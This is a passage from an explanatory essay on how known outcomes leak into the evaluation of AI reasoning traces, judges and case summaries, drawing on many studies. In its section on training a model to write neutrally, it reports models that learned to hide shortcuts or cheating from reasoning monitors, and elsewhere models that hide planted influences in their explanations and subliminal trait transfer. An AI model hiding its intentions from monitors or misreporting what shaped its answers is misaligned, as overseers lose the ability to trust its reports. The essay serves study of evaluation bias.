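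David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reports an even earlier signal. After only four tokens of reasoning, a probe comparing a trace that would end correctly with one that would not ranked the correct one higher 84% of the time. But half of the 1,500 problems were easy and half were hard, and one of the two models tested, Qwen3-8B, solved 85% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones. At those rates, someone who knew only which half each problem came from would get the ranking right 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Most of the early signal could therefore reflect question difficulty. Within the easy and hard halves, the probe scored 77% and 72%, although problems in each half still varied in difficulty. David also limited responses to 512 tokens, so some may have counted as wrong because they were cut off.

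*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared activations with text more directly. Among 412 responses that had not stated an answer after 48 tokens, a probe of the activations ranked correct responses above wrong ones 76% of the time, compared with 64% for a simple classifier using the question and the same 48 tokens. These figures are rough because only 45 of the responses were wrong, and the probe did not outperform every method that used the visible text. The question and opening words together can therefore carry some information about whether a response is correct before it states an answer.

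An evaluator who reads only the text cannot see the activations, so the information in them is not leakage by itself. It becomes leakage if someone gives the evaluator a probe's score or uses such a score to decide which traces to review.

### What the leak does to scoring

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, judges always saw the answer and had to say whether it was correct, either with or without seeing the reasoning. This is the reverse of the simplest test for the effect of a visible answer, in which judges would score the same steps with and without the answer. Qwen3-8B had answered 23% of the 500 factual questions correctly. The table shows how four of the judges treated its answers, with percentages worked out from the published rates.

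| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without trace | Wrong answers accepted, with trace | Correct answers rejected, without trace | Correct answers rejected, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

After reading the trace, the weakest of these judges accepted almost any answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much better at rejecting wrong answers, but it also rejected 44% of the correct ones. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the traces, every judge, including the stronger ones, accepted more answers after reading them. All of these models are now at least a year old, and newer judges may do better. The experiment shows that judges don't assess the quality of the reasoning separately from the correctness of the answer, but it doesn't measure how much knowing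 the answer changes their view of the reasoning.

Evidence closer to that question comes from process reward models, which developers train to score each step of a solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) looked at which step these models scored lowest, which matters because a whole solution is often rated by its worst step. Four publicly available models gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The researchers' own two models did this far less often on the same solutions, so the solutions can't explain the difference.

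The same study tested the models on 521 solutions that reached the correct answer through a faulty step. The researchers' own two models found the error 54% and 58% of the time, averaged over four sets of problems. The other models averaged between 4% and 38%. The correct answer may have made the faulty steps look acceptable, but these errors may also be harder to spot than others. A fair test would compare how often models find equally subtle errors in solutions with correct and incorrect answers.

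The outcome can also enter through the training labels. An inexpensive way to label a step is to have a model finish the solution several times from that point and check whether it ever reaches the correct answer. This label measures the chance of future success, so a faulty step can pass if the model tends to recover from it. The researchers trained one scoring model on 860,000 examples labelled this way and another on about 265,000 examples labelled by people. The second was clearly better at finding errors, with a combined accuracy score of 56.5 out of 100, against 40.1 for the first. But human labels don't solve everything. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that even failed solutions contain many correct steps before the first serious error, so a model trained on them can learn to reward steps that merely sound plausible.

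### When the steps prove the answer

A mathematician could object that trying to hide the answer from a judge is misguided. If every step is valid, the steps prove the answer, so showing them reveals it. There would also be little reason to hide the answer, because a judge who has checked a valid proof ought to conclude that the answer is correct.

The objection holds for valid solutions. The earlier definition of leakage doesn't help either, because it assumes an evaluator who can draw every inference. Such an evaluator would know the correct answer from the question alone, so no trace could leak it.

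Real judges have limited time and skill, and they don't know in advance which solutions are valid. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* reports that manual checks of solutions with correct answers found errors in a substantial share of them, and more often on harder problems, so the steps in those solutions do not prove the answer. A judge who knows that the answer is right has less reason to look for such an error. A judge who knows that the answer is wrong can infer that there is an error but still has to find it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that a label recording only whether the final answer was correct doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure.

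For mathematics, withholding the answer key therefore makes more sense than withholding the model's answer. The judge can see that the total is 47 but has to check the steps to know whether that is true. Withholding the key is easy, but it only works if the judge can check the steps. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment* argues that a model that can't tell whether an answer is correct is unlikely to be a reliable judge of the reasoning behind it, so giving a weak judge the key may improve its grading overall, even though it introduces outcome bias.

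Decisions under uncertainty are different, because a sound trace can precede a bad result. Suppose a model advises a council on whether to close a coastal road. The forecast gives a 10% chance of a flood, closing the road costs £2,000, and a flood on the open road would cost £15,000. The expected loss from leaving it open is £1,500, so the model recommends leaving it open, and the road floods. A judge can read the whole trace, including the recommendation, without learning about the flood. If the model had misread the forecast, the judge could find that mistake in the trace whether or not the road flooded.

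Hiding the outcome is possible and worthwhile here, and the conclusion can stay in the trace. Hedging doesn't leak the outcome, since a good forecast has to express uncertainty. The main requirements are that the model wrote the trace before the event, that nobody edited it afterwards, and that the council sent cases without floods for review as well as cases with them.

### Cutting or rewriting

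If the evaluator must not see the model's answer, a redactor can cut the trace off before the answer appears or rewrite it without the answer.

Cutting a trace short leaves the remaining words unchanged and often loses little useful reasoning. Kang and colleagues found that everything after the first candidate answer raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. But cutting also removes any later correction, including one that matters. If a redactor cut the invented trace after the first candidate, the judge would see the answer 53 and no sign that the model had noticed its mistake. If the redactor cut before the first candidate, almost none of the trace would remain.

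As with a case file, where a trace is cut must not depend on the outcome. Cheng and colleagues' method finds the first *correct* statement of the answer, so a redactor who cut traces there would leave those that never reached the correct answer at full length. Cutting at the first candidate answer, correct or not, avoids this, although an early candidate is still a sign that the problem was easy.

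Cutting a reasoning trace early can't guarantee that the answer stays hidden, because a capable judge may finish the reasoning, and the opening may itself hint at the answer. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that the first step of a trace closely resembled the conclusion, and that when the first step was wrong, the final answer usually was too.

Rewriting a reasoning trace can remove repeated answers, hedges and differences in length while keeping later corrections, but the evaluator then no longer judges what the model wrote. The rewriter may repair a faulty step without noticing or introduce a new error, and a rewriter who knows the answer may slant the new version.

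Irrelevant text can affect a trace's marks. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment* inserted four true but irrelevant sentences at the start of each trace. Qwen3-8B then accepted 61% of answers, down from 91%, and GPT-4o accepted 18%, down from 49%. The same sentences had a smaller effect at the end. A rewriter who makes some traces choppier than others could therefore change their marks without changing the logic.

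A more drastic rewrite keeps only the plan. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write short hints for hard maths problems, such as a suggestion to draw a tree diagram. Only 0.44% of the hints contained the correct answer, yet the hints raised the share of problems that a larger model could solve within 128 attempts from 19% to 39%. A plan can therefore be useful without stating the answer. But the small model saw only the problem and probably couldn't solve many of these problems, so it had few answers to leak. Someone who summarises a finished trace would have more to leak. A plan also leaves out the calculations, so a judge can assess the choice of method but can't find an arithmetic mistake.

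For most purposes, showing the original trace in two parts is safer than rewriting it. The judge scores the reasoning up to the first candidate answer and locks that score, then reads the rest and separately scores how well the model checked its work.

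## Why leakage is harder to prevent in text written by AI

A language model can summarise a thick case file for blinded review in seconds, and it will usually leave out how the patient fared if told to. But the outcome can still influence the rest of the summary, and a model that later judges the case may already have been exposed to the outcome.

### Writing around a secret

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven language models secret words, told them not to mention or hint at the words, and asked for short stories. Another copy of the same model then read two stories with different secret words and picked the one that went with a given word. None of the stories contained its secret word, yet for five of the seven models the guesser was right 64% to 79% of the time. Because the secret words had nothing to do with the task, the writer's foresight can't explain a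 reliable departure from the 50% expected by chance, so any such departure is leakage.

When the models were told more strictly to avoid any theme, image or wording associated with the secret word, the guesser was right only 9% to 30% of the time for six of the seven, far below chance. These models avoided the secret so thoroughly that the guesser usually chose the other story. With "patience" as the secret, for example, one model wrote about a man who hurls a plate at a wall and drives too fast. Anyone who knew about this habit could reverse the guesses and usually be right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret was "lighthouse".

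A secret in the prompt is more likely to show in a story than in a case summary, because a summary has to follow the facts, while almost nothing else in the prompt constrains a story. Short jokes leaked nothing, mainly because several models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. Detection of the secret also stayed near chance for four of the five models that wrote five-paragraph essays. A rigid format should therefore help, as the writing rules in the CAP trial did.

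*Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) instructed a tutor model not to reveal the answers to maths problems, and in most languages almost none of the model's helpful hints contained them. This offers limited reassurance, because the check looked only for the answer itself and would also have passed all of Holtzman and West's stories.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's ordinary output can carry information about a fact the model correctly refuses to state. A program trained to extract such information recovered whole Social Security numbers from AI agents. However, the program could interact with the agents, while a reviewer has only one finished summary to read.

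### Reasons written to fit an answer

Some developers create training data by giving a model a question and its answer and asking for the reasoning that connects them. A hospital would do something similar if it asked a model to write up the reasons for a decision after the outcome was known. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly reasoning produced this way depends on the answer.

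| Instruction to the writer | Word overlap with the answer | Dependence while writing | Answer recoverable from the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Write an abstract plan first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The middle score reflects how much easier each word is to predict for a model that can see the answer. If the model's probabilities were exact, this gain in predictability, summed over a whole trace, would equal the leakage I(Y;T|D), where D is the question, Y is the answer and T is the trace. The published scores are rescaled averages, so they don't convert into bits.

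Telling the model to conceal the answer slightly reduced the overlap in words but increased the dependence. Peng and colleagues compare this to trying not to think of a white bear, because a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. That may be the cause, but the scores don't establish it. The answer also became slightly harder to recover, so the evidence that the instruction barely helps is stronger than the evidence that it makes leakage worse.

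The abstract plan worked better. The model first listed steps such as "calculate the ratio", without their results, and then wrote the trace from that list. Much of the dependence remained, possibly because the model could see the answer throughout. Some of that dependence is harmless, because sound reasoning ought to make its conclusion easier to predict.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested the effect of a chance outcome in 256 invented tasks, in which an agent chose the more reliable of two tools and it happened to fail. A model read an account of each task and wrote a lesson for next time. A fresh session of the same model was then given the lesson, told of the failure and shown the full record of both tools before choosing a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the fresh sessions picked the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note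 replaced the lesson.

Adding an instruction to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand reduced the figure to 7.5%. A neutral instruction, used for both successes and failures, reduced it to 3.1%. The neutral instruction also invited the model to say if nothing needed to change, which may explain part of the reduction. The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never picked the worse tool after a failure, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39% of the time.

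The second session already knew about the failure, so this experiment shows that a chance outcome can bias what a model writes, but not that readers can infer that outcome from the text. Most of the effect also came from tasks whose records did not specify that failures were independent, where switching tools after a failure is not clearly a mistake.

### Summaries of a finished file

Developers who test AI doctors often have a language model write the test cases by summarizing hospital notes that staff completed after the diagnosis. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much these summaries reveal about the final diagnosis, which was the hidden outcome. They discarded any summary that stated the diagnosis, then asked four models to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses for 1,053 emergency patients. The models were right 39.7% of the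 time when given the summaries and 25.4% of the time when given a reconstruction of what staff had on record when the patient arrived.

Deleting the names of diagnoses from both versions left the gap unchanged. The words that helped most included symptoms and synonyms that a list of names would miss, such as "melena" (black stools that point to bleeding in the gut). Style explained little of the gap, since using the same model to rewrite the arrival records as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

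The 14-point gap is an upper limit on the leak because the arrival records lack the history that a doctor would have taken at the bedside. If a patient mentioned black stools then, that was legitimate evidence. The risk comes from summarising a finished file, whether a person or an AI does it. The problem was already present in the original discharge notes. When the four models read the history section of those notes, they were right 45.3% of the time, so the AI summaries leaked less than the text they came from.

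A filter for hindsight would catch only the most obvious cases. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether models can find wording that biases readers, lists phrases such as "it was inevitable" and "they should have known". It also lists citing early warnings selectively, which is much harder to detect because every sentence can be true.

### Judges that remember the outcome

Even perfect redaction does not blind a judge that learned the result in training. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, examined this with 675 phase 3 cancer trials from the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, 166 of which had stopped early. Four models read each trial's design and estimated its chance of running to completion.

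Part of their apparent skill came from updates to the registry. When a trial ends, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number who enrolled, so a trial that stopped early often looks small. When one completed trial was paired with one stopped trial, the completed trial had the higher ratio of actual to planned enrolment in 75.5% of pairs. Planned enrolment alone distinguished completed from stopped trials no better than chance. Fezzi found this by downloading old versions of the records, and anyone who redacts registry entries could do the same.

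Withholding enrolment lowered the models' scores only slightly, so the models may have been remembering the trials. Fezzi also removed each trial's title and registry number, then asked the models to identify the trial. Giving the exact eight-digit registry number is strong evidence of recall, because nobody could work it out from the trial's design. The models' own claims of recognition were not useful evidence, because they claimed to recognise 89% to 99% of the trials.

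The last three columns below show how often each model gave a completed trial a higher chance than a stopped one, with enrolment withheld.

| Model | Exact registry number given | All 675 trials | 136 trials final from 1 December 2025 | 43 trials final from 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 90% | 72% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 84% | 65% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 83% | 59% | 52% |
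| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46% | 72% | 57% | 63% |

The models were better at identifying trials than at recalling their results. When they gave a definite outcome from memory, they were right 72% to 87% of the time, but guessing "completed" for every trial would have been right about 75% of the time.

The usual test for memorisation is whether a model does worse on later cases. Fezzi first grouped the 675 trials by when their results appeared in the registry, and the models' performance held up well on the newest group. A conventional prediction program, which could not have memorised anything, fell from 79% to 55%. The newest trials therefore look harder, so the models' good results on them seem to rule out memorisation.

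But the models' training data already covered the newest group. Results typically appear about a year after a trial ends, and other sources may report the outcome sooner. All 675 trials had reached their main completion dates before Claude's training data ended in June 2026, and Claude gave the exact number for 66% of the newest group. The conventional program's performance had declined for an unrelated reason. It relied on enrolment, and the stopped trials in the newest group had run longer and recruited more patients, so their size no longer distinguished them.

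Fezzi therefore collected 136 other trials whose status became final only after GPT-5.5's training data ended on 1 December 2025. All four models did much worse on these, and Gemini and DeepSeek were not clearly better than chance. They may have done worse because they could no longer recall the outcomes or because these trials were harder to predict.

If memory gave Claude its advantage over GPT-5.5, the advantage should be largest for trials that ended after GPT-5.5's training cutoff but before Claude's. Claude led by 1 percentage point on those 93 trials and by 24 points on the 43 trials that neither model could have seen. This is evidence against memory as the source of Claude's lead, but it is weak because only 9 of the 43 trials had stopped early.

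The models remembered many trials, but it remains unclear how much this improved their forecasts. Recognition is itself a problem for blinded review, because a judge that can identify the case may know how it ended. Telling the judge to ignore what it knows is unlikely to help. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 forecasting questions with instructions to use only knowledge from before a given date, and found that the instructions did not work. Private files that never entered the training data are safer.

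### Hidden facts pieced together

Redactors tend to check one detail at a time, but language models can combine details from a whole file. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that prepares an expense report from a restaurant bill, a calendar, a contact card for a rival firm's recruiter and a search for "non-compete validity". Together these suggest that the employee is looking for another job, though none of them shows it alone.

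Across 1,000 invented cases of this kind, six AI agents disclosed the sensitive conclusion 88.6% of the time, although the task did not require it. Qiao and colleagues built every case so that the combined records would support the conclusion. The figure therefore shows that models readily make such inferences, but it does not measure how often real files allow them.

Removing dates can be just as ineffective. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), GPT-6 Luna read undated snapshots of prices, policy settings and headlines from 147 months and named the exact month in 81% of queries. A judge that can date a case this well can also recall what happened next. However, the study found no sign that the model's forecasts copied the errors in its recollections.

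Human reviewers named the applicant in 22% of the redacted grant applications described earlier, while Claude identified 69% of the cancer trials. These figures don't show that models identify redacted material better than people do, because the trials came from a public registry that was probably in Claude's training data, whereas the grant applications were confidential. A fair comparison would give people and models the same redacted files.

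Redaction can also add a cue. Zhu, Li and Mao found that replacing the names of diagnoses with a placeholder helped programs that read the text, because the placeholder became informative. Deleting the words avoids this problem if the gap isn't obvious.

### Style that reveals the source

Evaluators who compare AI systems usually don't know which system wrote which answer. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, Karaca, Başer and colleagues (2026) hid the chatbots' identities from two surgeons, who rated 120 answers about complications of wisdom-tooth removal, 30 from each of four chatbots. Some of Microsoft Copilot's answers contained source labels and recommendations referring to Ankara, where the researchers worked, although no question had mentioned the city.

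Those details could have identified the answers as Copilot's if they stayed in the copies the surgeons read. Copilot also had the lowest average rating, 3.92 out of 5, while the others averaged between 4.30 and 4.53. The low rating isn't evidence of bias by itself, because a later assessment found that Copilot had given the only potentially harmful recommendation and made both safety-critical omissions.

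Cues are harder to remove when they are part of what the evaluator has to rate. Olsen, Harbig and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice*, asked two doctors to rate 475 notes without telling them which an AI system had helped to write. The people who wrote the notes thought the AI had improved their structure, so structure was both a cue to the source and one of the qualities the raters had to judge. One rater scored the AI-assisted notes higher for overall quality than the other notes (4.63 against 4.00), and the other rater scored them lower (4.44 against 4.58). The raters may have reacted differently to a recognisable style, or they may have had different tastes.

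Knowing a summary's source reveals how the case ended only if the source depends on the outcome, as when a hospital has a model summarise the deaths and junior doctors summarise the recoveries. Using the same model, instructions and length limit for every file removes that link. Within the limit, length can still vary with the outcome, so it needs checking too.

### Signals that only training picks up

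Some patterns in AI text have no visible meaning. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12% before training, even though the lists contained nothing about owls. The effect appeared when both models had the same starting point, but generally not when they came from different families. In a follow-up, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed the effect.

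Cloud and colleagues found this effect when they trained a model on the numbers. When they put the numbers in a model's prompt instead, it did not pick up the preference, so there is no reason to think that a doctor or a model reading one summary would absorb a hidden verdict this way. The finding matters if someone trains a judge model on text written by a related model that knew the outcomes. Even then, the experiments tested whether models pass on general traits, not the result of a particular case.

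### Training a model to write neutrally

If instructions don't work well enough, a developer could try to train outcome cues out of a model's writing, but an accident at Google and an earlier experiment at OpenAI show one way this could go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports the OpenAI experiment, which deliberately penalised reasoning that revealed cheating. The model learned to hide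 its intentions and often went on cheating.

Penalizing a model for summaries that mention the outcome could leave less obvious leakage in place. If a detector looks for phrases such as "the family was informed", the model can avoid the penalty by dropping the phrase while still giving fatal cases a longer final paragraph. Training rewards any summary that passes the detector, so a falling detection rate doesn't show that the summaries have stopped leaking the outcome.

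Neither result shows that such training must fail. Both penalties targeted an account of behaviour, while the behaviour itself continued out of sight. A summary is itself the text that needs cleaning, and an auditor can test all of it. Peng and colleagues also had some success with training. Models trained to plan abstractly before writing did better on later tests than models trained on traces whose writer had tried to conceal the answer. Two AI judges found the planned traces less dependent on the answer.

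As in the machine test described earlier, a sensible penalty would target only what the summary adds to the decision-time facts, so that the model doesn't learn to remove evidence of poor care. The final test would need a different guesser, because the model may have learned to fool only the one used in training.

### What AI text makes easier

A doctor who has read the outcome in a file can't forget it on request, but a language model can be kept from knowing it by starting a fresh session that leaves it out. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared real ignorance of this kind with pretended ignorance. They had models make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without information on race and gender. GPT-4.1's answers with the information differed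 from its answers without it by an average of 3.9 units on a log-odds scale. When the prompt included the information but told the model to answer as if it didn't know it, the difference grew to 9.2 units.

A fresh copy of the model with a properly redacted prompt avoids the problem because it never sees the hidden information, and this should hold for outcomes as much as for race. But the redaction can be incomplete. When GPT-4.1 was told to ignore race and gender and chose to consult a fresh copy, it never stated the person's gender but left gendered pronouns in a third of its prompts. For a case summary, it is safer to have software cut the record at the decision and give the model only the earlier part. This stops the model from slanting the summary to fit an outcome it has read, but the earlier record may still reveal the outcome, and the model may remember the case if it was public.

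AI can also write an account of a decision before the outcome is known. The system in Olsen and colleagues' study used the conversation to draft a note at the end of each consultation, when nobody could know how the patient would fare. It deleted the draft within 24 hours, and the researchers didn't measure how much the doctors had changed. A hospital that kept such drafts would have an account of each decision unaffected by hindsight and could use it to identify later edits.

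A timestamp can prove that nobody altered a text afterwards. Before the main run of the experiment on lessons, Nakayashiki posted the plan, code and prompts publicly and recorded a digital fingerprint of the files in the Bitcoin ledger. Changing a single character would have changed the fingerprint. But a timestamp doesn't show that the text is the only version. Someone could stamp both a confident and a doubtful account of every decision, then present whichever suited the result. Timestamps give strong protection only if the system automatically stamps one account of each decision, and they can't protect old cases.

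The most useful advantage of a model may be that it can summarise the same patient many times, whereas a person would remember the first attempt. An auditor can take a record that stops at the decision, add a line saying that the patient recovered or died, and tell the model to leave the ending out of its summary. If a coin toss picks the line, the patient's condition can't help anyone guess the invented ending. A guesser who beats chance over enough summaries has therefore detected slanted writing.

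This sort of testing is cheap. Nakayashiki paid $298 for about 90,000 answers, or a third of a cent each. At that price, the 1,600 guesses that would overburden a review panel would cost about $5. Whole case files would cost more than Nakayashiki's short prompts, and the auditor would still need some human guessers, as with any machine test.

An auditor who wants to know whether a cue affected an AI judge should remove the cue, run the judge again and compare the marks. Asking the judge to explain its marks is a poor substitute. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted a sentence in three models' reasoning that told them to leave an obvious name, such as Einstein, off a list. The models usually complied. When the sentence gave an outrageous reason, they admitted its influence in only 1% to 18% of their explanations, depending on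 the model, and otherwise tended to give a respectable but unrelated reason.
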